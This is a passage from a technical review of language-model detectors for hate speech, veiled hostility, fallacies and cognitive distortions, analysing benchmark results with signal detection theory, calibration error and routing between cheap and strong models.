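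This is a plausible account of RoBERTa, but the model may have learned the first habit from its labels. The annotation guidelines count pejorative terms for Palestinians, such as "terrorists", as bias, and give the example of a headline about President Biden's response to a "Hamas Terrorist Attack". The paper gives less evidence for this account of GPT-5, and notes that GPT-5 handled posts with several actors more consistently than RoBERTa. A direct test would be to swap the names of the two sides, or put the same sentence inside and outside quotation marks, and check whether the label changes as it should.

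### Hostility phrased as reasoned argument

A writer can also leave out the hateful conclusion and let readers draw it. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, built a test from such arguments. They started with 4,745 real hateful posts and had a language model turn each one's message into an argument with this structure:

1. A widely shared belief: groups that increase crime harm the community.
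2. A claim about the target: this group increases crime in our town.
3. An unstated premise: this group harms our community.
4. An unstated conclusion: the town should expel them.

Only the first two steps appear in the text. A second version replaces the group's name with a hint, and a third also hides the hostility behind phrases such as "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs". The table shows the percentage of texts that each model flagged as hateful. The last row shows how often most annotators thought a reader could infer the hostile message.

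| | Original post | Argument | Group hinted at | Hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 detectors | 77 | 44 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 70 | 49 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97 | 74 | 57 | 42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94 | 73 | 54 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 79 | 49 | 29 | 11 |
| Hostility clear to annotators | – | 85 | 76 | 64 |

The drop is large, but the way the test was built exaggerates it. The researchers kept an original post only if at least eight of 11 detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the 12 they then tested. They also discarded arguments that two other hate-speech classifiers flagged. This filtering selected original posts that were easy to detect and arguments that were hard to detect. In the veiled version, more than a third of the texts didn't strike most annotators as hateful, so it would be wrong to flag every veiled text.

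The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B flagged less than the much smaller Gemma at every level, and Su and colleagues conclude that generic reasoning isn't enough. But the table counts only hateful texts, so a model that flags almost anything would score well. Their smaller test also included matching non-hostile arguments, such as one for welcoming a group instead of expelling it. GPT-5 mini classified 72.6% of these texts correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS 55.1%, where guessing would give about 50%. On a balanced sample of 500 such texts, the annotators' majority matched the intended label 85.7% of the time. This comparison is fairer, and people were still much more accurate than the models. But it doesn't include Gemma, so we can't tell whether the smaller model was more accurate or just flagged more.

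In a further experiment, the researchers added the unstated premise to the prompt, and Qwen3 4B flagged 92.4% of the veiled texts, up from 23.0%. The researchers take this to mean that the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer the missing premise. This is probably partly right, but the premise "this group harms our community" is itself hostile, so the model no longer had to infer anything. The researchers also did not test how many harmless texts the model would flag if equivalent premises were added to them.

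An informed reader can often work out the missing premise from the text, unlike the author's identity. Better reasoning could therefore reduce errors most in these cases, although the one reasoning model in the main comparison didn't reduce them.

### Telling the causes apart

When a model's label differs from the gold label, the model may have lacked a fact, misread the rule or been right about a text that the annotators mislabelled. All three count as the same error in macro-F1, but different experiments can separate them:

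| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Tell both the model and new annotators who wrote the post, or show them the thread | Both change their answers, and the model's errors fall |
| Misread rule | Have experts label each part of the rule, such as targeting and abuse | The model has the facts but gets a part wrong |
| Label that breaks its definition | Have experts apply the written definition to the disputed texts | The new labels agree with the model and not with the old labels |

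The first experiment needs new annotators because, if the original annotators saw less context than the model, their labels can make its correct answers look wrong, as may have happened with some of Haiku's labels. The second and third experiments need labels that most datasets lack. *To Jev or Not?* recommends collecting them by labelling the same texts under several definitions, one criterion at a time.

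*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation for images with text, separately scores whether a model identifies the rule that applies and whether it detects when there is too little information to decide. The two-label tests in HateDecide (the evaluation in *To Jev or Not?*) and SoftHateBench forced a choice between hateful and harmless, so a model had to guess when the answer depended on who was speaking.

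## Detecting cognitive biases and faulty arguments in text

Missing information is an even bigger obstacle when a detector has to judge how a writer was thinking. Three kinds of faulty thinking leave different evidence in a text:

- A cognitive bias lies in how the writer reached a judgement. The evidence is what they ignored, for example, or which number they started from, and the text may not record it.
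- A logical fallacy is a defect in an argument, whoever makes it. The evidence is the link between the reasons and the conclusion, which is usually on the page.
- A cognitive distortion is a clinical term for a pattern of biased thinking that psychologists often associate with depression or anxiety. The evidence is a stated thought, such as "I failed this interview, I'll never get a job".

### Anchoring in an investment rationale

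Suppose an investor writes, "I bought these shares at £80. They're at £50 now, but I think they're worth about £80, so I'm keeping them." This looks like anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, but an investor who had calculated a value of £80 from the company's earnings and bought the shares for that reason could write the same note.

Establishing anchoring requires knowing what the investor would have estimated after paying a different price. An experimenter can test this in a group by giving everyone the same accounts but telling half of them that they paid £80 and the other half that they paid £40. If their average estimates are £70 and £50 respectively, the purchase price influenced them, but the experiment doesn't show that any particular person was anchored. No amount of reasoning about the note can reveal what this investor would have estimated after paying a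 different price, so the best answer is "possibly anchored", with a question about how the investor valued the company.

If the investor had written slightly different notes, a reader could see errors in them. "They once sold for £80, so they must be worth £80" is a bad argument whatever the investor was thinking. "They fell after I bought them, so I ruin everything I touch" is a distortion called overgeneralisation.

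In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) avoided part of this problem by labelling passages that could trigger a bias in the reader, rather than biases in the writer. They still had to leave out confirmation bias, because it depends on what a particular reader already believes and can't be identified from the passage alone.

### A perfect score on circular reasoning

Lemieux and colleagues report near-perfect detection of six faults: confirmation bias, circular reasoning, false causality, straw man arguments, hidden assumptions and mirror imaging (assuming that others will act as you would). The list mixes biases with fallacies, and a hidden assumption is not necessarily an error.

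The researchers wrote a structured prompt with explicit directions for recognising each fault and gave it to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. For comparison, they gave Mixtral and the larger Llama 3 70B a basic instruction to detect the fault. These are the results for circular reasoning, out of 373 texts:

| Model | Basic prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 209 (56%) | 373 (100%) |
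| Llama 3 70B | 150 (40%) | not tested |

Over all six faults, Mixtral with the structured prompt made three errors in about 2,160 judgements.

This score is hard to trust because the annotators could see the models' answers when they judged each text, and a fluent explanation may have swayed them. Independent labels would almost certainly have contained some mistakes. If just 1% of the labels were wrong, and the mistakes were unrelated to the model's answers, even a perfect detector would match all 373 only about 2% of the time. The paper mentions measures of agreement between annotators but gives no figures.

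The researchers had also refined the prompt in an earlier phase, when annotators corrected the model's wrong answers on 4,321 texts. The final test used additional texts, so the prompt wasn't simply fitted to the test set. But the annotators had learned to look for the same logical patterns the prompt described. The score may therefore show that Mixtral could apply the team's framework without showing that other experts would find the same faults.

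The annotators labelled most of the texts "no bias", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored over 50% on circular reasoning, better than Llama's 40%. Llama must have labelled many texts biased or unclear when the annotators found no bias. Much of the structured prompt's benefit may have come from stopping this over-flagging.

Lemieux and colleagues conclude that prompting matters more than size. Their results suggest that the structured prompt helped Mixtral, but comparing the two effects requires a result for Llama with the same prompt, which the table lacks. Llama might also have reached 100%. The models come from different families, too, and differ less in size than their names suggest, since Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters in total.

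Other experiments rank the models differently. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B had an average macro-F1 of 0.52 on five argument-reasoning tasks, compared with 0.40 for Mixtral given the same basic prompts. The best prompt can also depend on the model. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025), small Llama models usually classified fallacies best with a prompt built around an explanation, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained most from one that ranked several kinds of query.

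### Finding a fallacy and naming it

Larger models scored higher in most of the model families that Ajjour and colleagues tested. On the same five tasks, three of which involve fallacies, the average score rose from 0.39 for Llama 8B to 0.52 for Llama 70B, and from 0.34 for Qwen3 4B to 0.48 for Qwen3 32B. Mistral 7B and 22B both averaged about 0.35. Larger models may also be harder to mislead with faulty arguments, which is a different ability from detecting them. In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), Llama's resistance to slippery-slope arguments was 75% at 8B, 87% at 70B and only slightly higher, 88%, at 405B.

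Two tasks in *ArgBench* help separate detecting a fallacy from naming it. In one, the model decides whether an argument is an ad hominem, an attack on a person instead of their argument. In the other, it chooses which of 13 fallacies a sentence contains. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the first task and under 0.1 on the second.

| Model | Ad hominem, direct answer | Ad hominem, chain of thought | 13 fallacies, direct answer | 13 fallacies, chain of thought |
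|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 22B | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Qwen scored much lower at naming fallacies when it used chain of thought, but much of the drop comes from the experimental set-up. On 78% of the argument-reasoning items, Qwen reached its output limit before answering, and the researchers then assigned a random label. In one item, a student claimed to deserve an A for studying during a grandmother's funeral. Qwen's reasoning included the right answer, appeal to emotion, but went on to other fallacies until it reached the limit. Llama sometimes left out the marker that the scoring program needed to find its answer. These results are a poor measure of how well either model reasoned.

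Some of the labels marked wrong are also defensible. One argument for objective morality invoked the torture of babies. Llama labelled it a false dilemma and the gold label was appeal to emotion, but it could easily be both. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025) allowed for this in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* by keeping two experts' separate labels for 20 fallacy types and treating both as valid.

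### Recognising the pattern without judging it

A model can correctly identify the pattern of an argument and still be wrong to call the argument a fallacy. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate and citing a talk-show host about it are both appeals to authority, but only the second is an appeal to false authority, because the host isn't qualified.

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that benchmarks hardly test whether a model can distinguish a fallacy from a valid argument with the same pattern. Two annotators examined 183 texts labelled as free of fallacies in four benchmarks (κ = 0.74). Only three used the pattern of a listed fallacy validly. A model could therefore score well by treating every appeal to an expert as a fallacy.

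To fill the gap, the researchers had a language model write valid arguments for eight such patterns. Three other annotators confirmed that 67 of a sample of 72 were valid. A fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged 59% of the new arguments, compared with 17% of the benchmark's own valid comments. Two Claude models, answering without a chain of thought, also made more false alarms on the new arguments:

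| Model | Benchmark's valid comments wrongly flagged | New valid arguments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24% | 38% |

The larger tier did much better, but Sonnet 5 is also from a newer generation. This comparison also doesn't show whether it missed more real fallacies. Asking a model to name the type of fallacy can change whether it finds one. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, both models flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's own comments.

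Fettach and De Bie found a similar weakness in six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The models had to find nine types of bias trigger in 50 news articles, such as stereotyping, hindsight bias and authority bias, where a source's standing replaces evidence. Two trained annotators agreed moderately on which triggers each article contained (κ = 0.53).

With ten labelled articles in the prompt, the models had F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.69, pooled over all articles and triggers, while the annotators scored 0.75 against each other. When the models had to mark the passages responsible, the best score was 0.22, compared with 0.50 between the annotators. In one article, all six models marked a sentence as authority bias when it only cited a public health agency for a fact. The models had only one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions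 might reduce such errors.

### Distortions that the writer never states

Naming the type of a cognitive distortion is clearly harder than detecting that one is present. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) used 2,530 messages from people seeking a therapist's advice, labelled for ten types of distortion. When two of the original annotators labelled the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time.

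A small classifier fine-tuned on these labels scored 0.77 at detecting a distortion and 0.38 at naming the main one, measured by weighted F1, which gives common classes more weight. Detection is easier to get right by chance, so Sharma and colleagues correct both scores for chance, as κ does for agreement. The chance score is the sum of the squared class shares, about 0.52 for detection and 0.17 for naming. The corrected scores are 0.52 and 0.26, so the classifier was still about twice as good at detection.

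Sharma and colleagues then tested whether language models could provide more reliable labels. GPT-4 was very consistent over five runs (κ = 0.78), but a consistent label can still be wrong. One mother wrote that her five-year-old heard voices. With one prompt and setting, GPT-4 labelled this "personalisation", or taking undue blame, in all five runs, while GPT-4o labelled it "no distortion" in all five. Three psychology experts reviewed 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the original labels differed. They showed no clear preference for either set of labels and agreed poorly with each other (κ = 0.20).

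Many of the messages describe events and feelings but no distorted thought. A therapist would ask what the person was thinking before naming a distortion, but a model given only the message has to classify it without that information.

Models seem to agree better with human experts when they have to quote their evidence. *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse* required models to label a distortion only if they could quote the words that showed it. Their labels agreed well with a psychologist's on 1,000 texts (κ = 0.73). The study used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model o1-mini on different shares of the texts, so the overall figure doesn't show which was better. No published experiment seems to isolate how model size or turning on reasoning affects the detection of cognitive distortions.

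### Does reasoning help more with fallacies?

Reasoning could help more with detecting fallacies than with detecting social bias, because an argument's form is sometimes enough to show that it is invalid. For example, "If it rains, the ground gets wet. The ground is wet, so it rained" is invalid even if it did rain, because a sprinkler could have wet the ground. A model can find such a counterexample by reasoning, without knowing anything about the writer.

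The most direct test is in *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 502 joke questions from Reddit, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?", and two of the researchers labelled them with 14 types of fallacy. They mixed these with 502 sound sentences from the web. All nine models missed very few fallacies but wrongly flagged many sound sentences, and the reasoning models tended to do this more than the best non-reasoning models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking flagged advice that beginners should start on a flat board as an overly general rule.

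Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are nevertheless better at naming fallacies. Their scoring method subtracts points for every wrong label, which favors models that offer few labels, as o3-mini did. The table below uses a simpler measure, the percentage of correct labels that appear anywhere in the model's answer, averaged over 11 types of fallacy. The second column covers 220 sentences that the researchers generated from formal rules, 20 for each type.

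| Comparison | Reddit posts | Generated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 45 → 52 | 79 → 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 47 | 80 → 75 |
| GPT-4o → o3-mini | 41 → 38 | 87 → 75 |

Only the Claude comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning, and it shows a seven-point gain on the Reddit posts and none on the other set. Some types have only a handful of Reddit posts, so a few answers could account for much of that gain.

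Two of the types, inverse error and improper transposition, are faults of form like the argument about rain. Of the 40 generated sentences of these types, Claude labeled 38 correctly without thinking and 39 with it. DeepSeek-R1 got 38 right and V3 got 35, while GPT-4o and o3-mini both got 35. These small gains fit the idea that reasoning helps with form, but the models had little room to improve. Claude's score on circular arguments fell from 20 out of 20 to 15 with thinking on, even though these should also be easy to check.

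Reasoning training doesn't guarantee success even on pure deduction. In *JustLogic* (2025), o1-mini lost its advantage over ordinary models once a proof reached four steps. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at every proof length and scored 0.84 on the longest proofs. A 2026 model may therefore check an argument's form far better than the models Xu and colleagues tested.

However, most fallacies in these datasets depend on facts as well as form. Detecting them requires facts such as whether an expert is qualified or whether one event caused another, and a larger model may get more of these facts right without reasoning for longer. There is too little evidence to tell whether reasoning helps more with fallacies than with social bias. A fair test would compare one current model's errors with thinking on and off, using formal fallacies, informal fallacies and stereotypes, each mixed with harmless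 texts that follow the same pattern.

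## Better discrimination or a different threshold for flagging

A new model that finds more biased texts than an old one may be better at telling biased texts from neutral ones, or it may just flag more texts of both kinds. Telling them apart better usually takes a better model, labelled data or more computation, but getting a model to flag more texts takes almost no effort. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a model tells the texts apart and how readily it flags them.

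### Two overlapping curves

The theory treats a detector as if it scored each text on how biased it looks and flagged every text above a threshold. Biased texts score higher on average, but some neutral texts score higher than some biased ones, so no threshold avoids all errors.

The simplest version assumes that the scores of biased and neutral texts form two bell curves with the same spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

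d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate (recall) and F is the false alarm rate (false positive rate). The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means the detector flags readily.

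Suppose a detector finds 84% of biased texts and wrongly flags 16% of neutral ones. Its d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and its c is 0. If the developer lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the detector finds 98% of biased texts and wrongly flags 50% of neutral ones. Both rates rise, but d′ is still 2.

### Luna and Sol on the same posts

The HateXplain results in *To Jev or Not?* show how much a threshold can affect a score. The test set has 594 hateful posts and 1,330 others. GPT-5.6 Luna had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.49, while GPT-6 Sol had 0.78 and 0.64. The paper doesn't calculate d′, but these rounded figures are enough to estimate it:

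| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts found | 0.94 × 594 ≈ 558 | 0.78 × 594 ≈ 463 |
| All posts flagged | 558 / 0.49 ≈ 1,140 | 463 / 0.64 ≈ 724 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | about 581 | about 261 |
| False alarm rate | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| c | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Macro-F1 (reported) | 0.677 | 0.776 |

Sol's macro-F1 is about 10 points higher than Luna's, but its d′ is no better. The small difference in d′ could easily be chance, since each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 from sampling alone. Nearly all of Sol's lead seems to come from flagging fewer posts. If Luna's threshold were high enough to give it Sol's false alarm rate, Luna would find about 80% of the hateful posts and have a macro-F1 of about 0.78.

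The result comes from one dataset, and both models ran with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show that they discriminate equally well in general. A different threshold can also reflect a difference in how the task is interpreted. HateXplain counts posts that are only offensive as not hateful, and Luna may have applied the definition of hate more broadly.

The equal-spread assumption also matters. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested it with three small models that answered factual questions. The "signal" was a correct answer, and the score was the probability the model assigned to its own answer. In all 42 conditions, the scores for wrong answers were less spread out than those for correct answers, with an estimated 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread.

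If the scores of non-hateful posts were less spread out than those of hateful posts by the same ratio, Luna would find 83% to 88% of the hateful posts at Sol's false alarm rate, more than Sol's 78%. If their spread were instead more than about 1.1 times that of the hateful posts, Sol would find more at that rate. One hit rate and one false alarm rate per model aren't enough to tell which is true.

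Detectors that return scores allow a better test, because an evaluator can try every threshold. AUC, the ranking measure that Gordon and colleagues used for toxic comments, doesn't depend on the model's threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied whether models can recognise AI-written text, calculated d′ from AUC as √2 × z(AUC). Luna and Sol can't be tested this way because they returned only labels.

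### Size and reasoning by the same measure

The same calculation helps with the earlier comparisons of the two Llama sizes in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark and of the sarcasm rates estimated from Guo and colleagues' scores.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias, Llama 8B, no examples | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Social bias, Llama 70B, no examples | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
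| Social bias, Llama 8B, ten examples | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Social bias, Llama 70B, ten examples | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Sarcasm, Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sarcasm, Llama-3.1-8B, chain of thought | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.8 | −0.9 |

Without examples, the larger Llama discriminated better and had a higher threshold for flagging. With ten examples, most of its advantage came from the threshold. Averaged across the two classes, the 8B model's accuracy was 62% and the 70B model's was 70%, but the 8B model would have reached about 68% with the 70B model's threshold. Their values of d′, which measures discrimination, were so close that rounding in the published rates could account for the difference. Adding the examples raised d′ much more than using the larger model did.

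Chain of thought roughly doubled d′, the measure of discrimination, on sarcasm, even though macro-F1 fell. The d′ figures assume equal spreads for the two classes, and a hit rate as extreme as 0.98 makes d′ especially sensitive to that assumption.

No such assumption is necessary when both error rates fall. Moving a threshold can't reduce both, so the detector must be separating the texts better. This seems to have happened in the BiasGuard experiments that added written rules to the prompt. Besides cutting Llama's false alarms, the rules reduced its misses from about 26% to 21% of all texts. GPT-4o also improved on both.

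### Moving the threshold with a prompt or a few labels

Many prompts mainly change how readily a model acts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured this on a related task, refusing unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. They gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Some told the model to prioritise refusing unsafe requests, and others told it to answer directly where possible.

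All 13 models refused more readily with the "refuse" prompts than with the "answer" prompts. The average c was 0.30 with the "refuse" prompts and 0.55 with the "answer" prompts. The kind of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′, which depended mostly on the model. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more without reliably improving their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests per condition, so the evidence is strongest for the ten open models.

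An instruction such as "watch carefully for stereotypes" could have the same effect on a bias detector. Recall would rise even if the model just flagged more text without getting better at telling biased text from unbiased text.

A developer with some labelled texts can set the threshold directly. *To Jev or Not?* did this for three decision models, which return a score for each possible answer. One of them, a small open model called Laya, had a macro-F1 of 0.733 on HateXplain with the default threshold. The researchers used 200 labelled posts to choose the threshold with the highest macro-F1. Applying it to the test posts raised Laya's score to 0.795, above GPT-6 Sol's 0.776, without any change to the model.

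This control also changes how to read the results of splitting a decision into questions. Asking Laya separately about targeting and abuse raised its score on the same posts to 0.775, a smaller gain than tuning the threshold gave. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, splitting the decision was significantly better than tuning in one and significantly worse in three. Tuning raised macro-F1 in seven of the nine, though by only 0.1 points in one of them, and lowered it slightly in the other two.

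### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A confidence score can also help a developer decide which labels to keep, if high confidence really does mean that a label is likely to be right. The usual test is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over bins *b*.

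*n*_b is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total number. Suppose a model labels 60 texts with 0.95 confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then labels 40 with 0.65 confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

Ibrahim and Zaki calculated ECE with 15 bins for each of their social science tasks. They asked the language models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label, while Jev, the commercial decision model, returned its confidence automatically. This table gives medians over 15 tasks for some of the models:

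| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling | Share of answers with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.121 | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.132 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 0.076 | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 0.060 | 53% | 65% |
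| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.133 | 86% | 64% |

Luna was the most overconfident model in the table. Among Anthropic's models, calibration improved with each larger size tier, although Haiku 4.5 is also from an older generation. Google's models don't show the same pattern, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher error than the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.215). Part of the Claude models' lead may come from the choice of bins, because their stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. When each bin held the same number of answers, Sonnet's ECE doubled to 0.156, about the same as Jev's, while Opus still had the lowest (0.089).

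Much of the overconfidence is easy to correct. Ibrahim and Zaki used three other labelled tasks, including implicit hate, to fit a single number *T* for each model. They converted each confidence *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divided the result by *T* and converted it back to a probability. For Luna, *T* was about 6, which turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.62. The correction shrank the gap between Luna's ECE and Opus's from 0.27 to 0.05. Opus's ECE became slightly worse, which can happen when a correction fitted to one set of tasks is applied to others.

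Rescaling brings a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy on average, but it doesn't change which answers have the highest confidence. If the model's confidence was as high for wrong answers as for right ones before rescaling, it will be afterward too.

For the same reason, a low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't show which labels are doubtful. Ibrahim and Zaki found something close to this in a decision model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its ECE was 0.128, lower than Jev's, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

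### Sending uncertain texts to a stronger model

If confidence identifies the doubtful labels, a developer can keep a cheap model's label wherever its confidence reaches a threshold and send the other texts to a stronger model or a person, much as the sexism detector in *When in Doubt, Consult* did. The total cost is that of running the cheap model on every text and the second model on the texts it receives. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, Jev cost $0.027 per 1,000 items and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.86. The table gives median results over the 15 tasks, on which Jev alone had a median accuracy of 61.0%.

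| Second model | Keep Jev's label if confidence is at least | Combined accuracy | Second model alone | Cost compared with second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.4% | 67.8% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 63.9% | 62.2% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 63.8% | 62.6% | 84% |

The combination with Gemini was almost as accurate as Gemini alone for just over half the price. The other two combinations were more accurate than either of their models alone, which is possible because the models make mistakes on different items. Savings depend on a large price difference between the models. Gemma costs only about twice as much as Jev, and with a threshold of 0.8, using both cost 13% more than using Gemma for everything.

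*To Jev or Not?* tried the same idea on hate speech. It sent the 20% of texts that Laya was least certain about to a commercial model:

| Dataset | Laya alone | 20% sent to GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.658 | 0.729 | 0.897 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.682 |
| HateXplain | 0.730 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

These are macro-F1 scores. For every 1,000 texts, sending a fifth to Sol would cost about $0.24, based on its price of $1.18 per 1,000 texts on another of the study's datasets. Sending a fifth captured most of the difference between the two models on HateXplain, but less than a third of it on Dynamic.

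Sending the same HateXplain posts to GPT-5.6 Luna lowered the score to 0.714. Luna's d′ suggests that it separates these posts about as well as Sol does, so the likely problem is its threshold for flagging. A developer therefore needs to check a second model's threshold as well as its ability before using it. Tuning Laya's own threshold on 200 labelled posts gave a better result on HateXplain than sending posts to either commercial model.

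### When the confident answers are wrong

Routing fails if the cheap model is confident in its mistakes, because those texts never reach the second model. The clearest example is Ibrahim and Zaki's empathy task, which is to label whether a reply in a peer-support conversation explores the other person's feelings "strongly", "weakly" or "not at all". Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 but labelled only 38% of those correctly, barely better than its 37% accuracy over all the items.

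If a developer kept the confident labels and sent the remaining 22% to people who never made a mistake, overall accuracy would be only 0.78 × 0.38 + 0.22 ≈ 52%. On the misinformation task, where Jev was highly confident about 53% of items and right on 89% of those, the same procedure would give about 94%.

Jev's main mistake was labelling most replies "not at all", and the language models did little better. Even Claude Opus 5, which had the lowest median ECE, had an ECE of 0.514 on this task and labelled 39% of items correctly. Good calibration on other tasks therefore did not predict good calibration on this one. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small labelled sample for each new kind of judgement.

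Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a system for moderating hate speech in which three language models judge each post. If they all agree, the system accepts their verdict, and no later step can correct it. In one test, the models agreed on 143 posts and were wrong on 31 of them (22%). Their shared verdict was wrong 13% of the time when the dataset's three annotators had also been unanimous, and 45% of the time when the annotators had split.

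High confidence may therefore hide the disputed posts that most need a person's judgement. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this on politeness, the one task for which they had each annotator's score. In the six models they checked, confidence was almost unrelated to how much the five annotators disagreed. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for Opus 5, which was slightly more confident, rather than less, about the requests that people disagreed on.

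## The detector's own biases

A model's own associations affect how it judges texts. If it associates a group with crime, it may wrongly flag harmless posts that mention the group, or treat an accusation against the group as fact and leave it unflagged. These errors then affect some groups more than others, even if the model makes fewer errors overall.

Suppose 900 neutral posts mention group A and 100 mention group B, and a developer replaces an old detector with a new one:

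| | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | All wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| New detector | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |

The overall false alarm rate falls by about a third, while the rate for group B doubles. In effect, the new detector has a lower threshold for flagging posts about group B. A single average, such as the over-fairness rate in the BiasGuard study, would show only the improvement.

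### A political lean in GPT-3.5

In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label political news articles "left", "right", "center" or "uncertain" to see whether its errors were uneven. One of their datasets, FlipBias, has 1,022 sets of three articles about the same event, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning.

GPT-3.5 labelled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles "center", about six percentage points more than the share of right-leaning articles it labelled that way. It therefore placed the centre somewhat further left than the human labellers did. But this lean explains little of its poor performance, because it also labelled more than half of the right-leaning articles "center".

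Some topics had much larger gaps than the six-point average. The gap was 44 points for articles about the use of quotations in journalism. For media coverage of the Trump administration it was −58 points, meaning that the model mistook right-leaning articles for centrist ones far more often than it did left-leaning ones. Topics averaged only about 80 articles, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Lin and colleagues also had to assume that the human labels were unbiased. If the labels leaned too, the gap would measure the difference between the model's lean and theirs.

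GPT-3.5 also tended to rate its own writing as neutral. It gave the label "center" to about 70% of the articles it had written, while cruder methods based on similarity to real articles gave that label to around 15% of them.

### Who would accept this text?

Unlike Lin and colleagues' method, the test designed by Mothilal and colleagues doesn't need gold labels. They study "second-order bias", which is social bias in a judgement about social bias, and take their definition of bias from the theory of knowledge.

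Someone who sees a person keep a promise may conclude that the person is trustworthy. But that step already assumes that such behaviour is a sign of trustworthiness, so using the observation to prove that people are generally trustworthy would be circular. Some philosophers argue for epistemic entitlement, the idea that people may rationally accept a few beliefs of this kind without evidence because inquiry can't start without them.

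The belief that only people from group A are generally trustworthy can play the same role in a prejudiced person's thinking. It seems self-evident to them and shapes whom they believe, but inquiry doesn't depend on it and evidence can refute it. Mothilal and colleagues call this misplaced epistemic entitlement. On their account, a biased text expresses such a belief, so people who hold the belief find the text acceptable, while people who reason from evidence don't. We can't infer the gender, race or religion of either group from the text.

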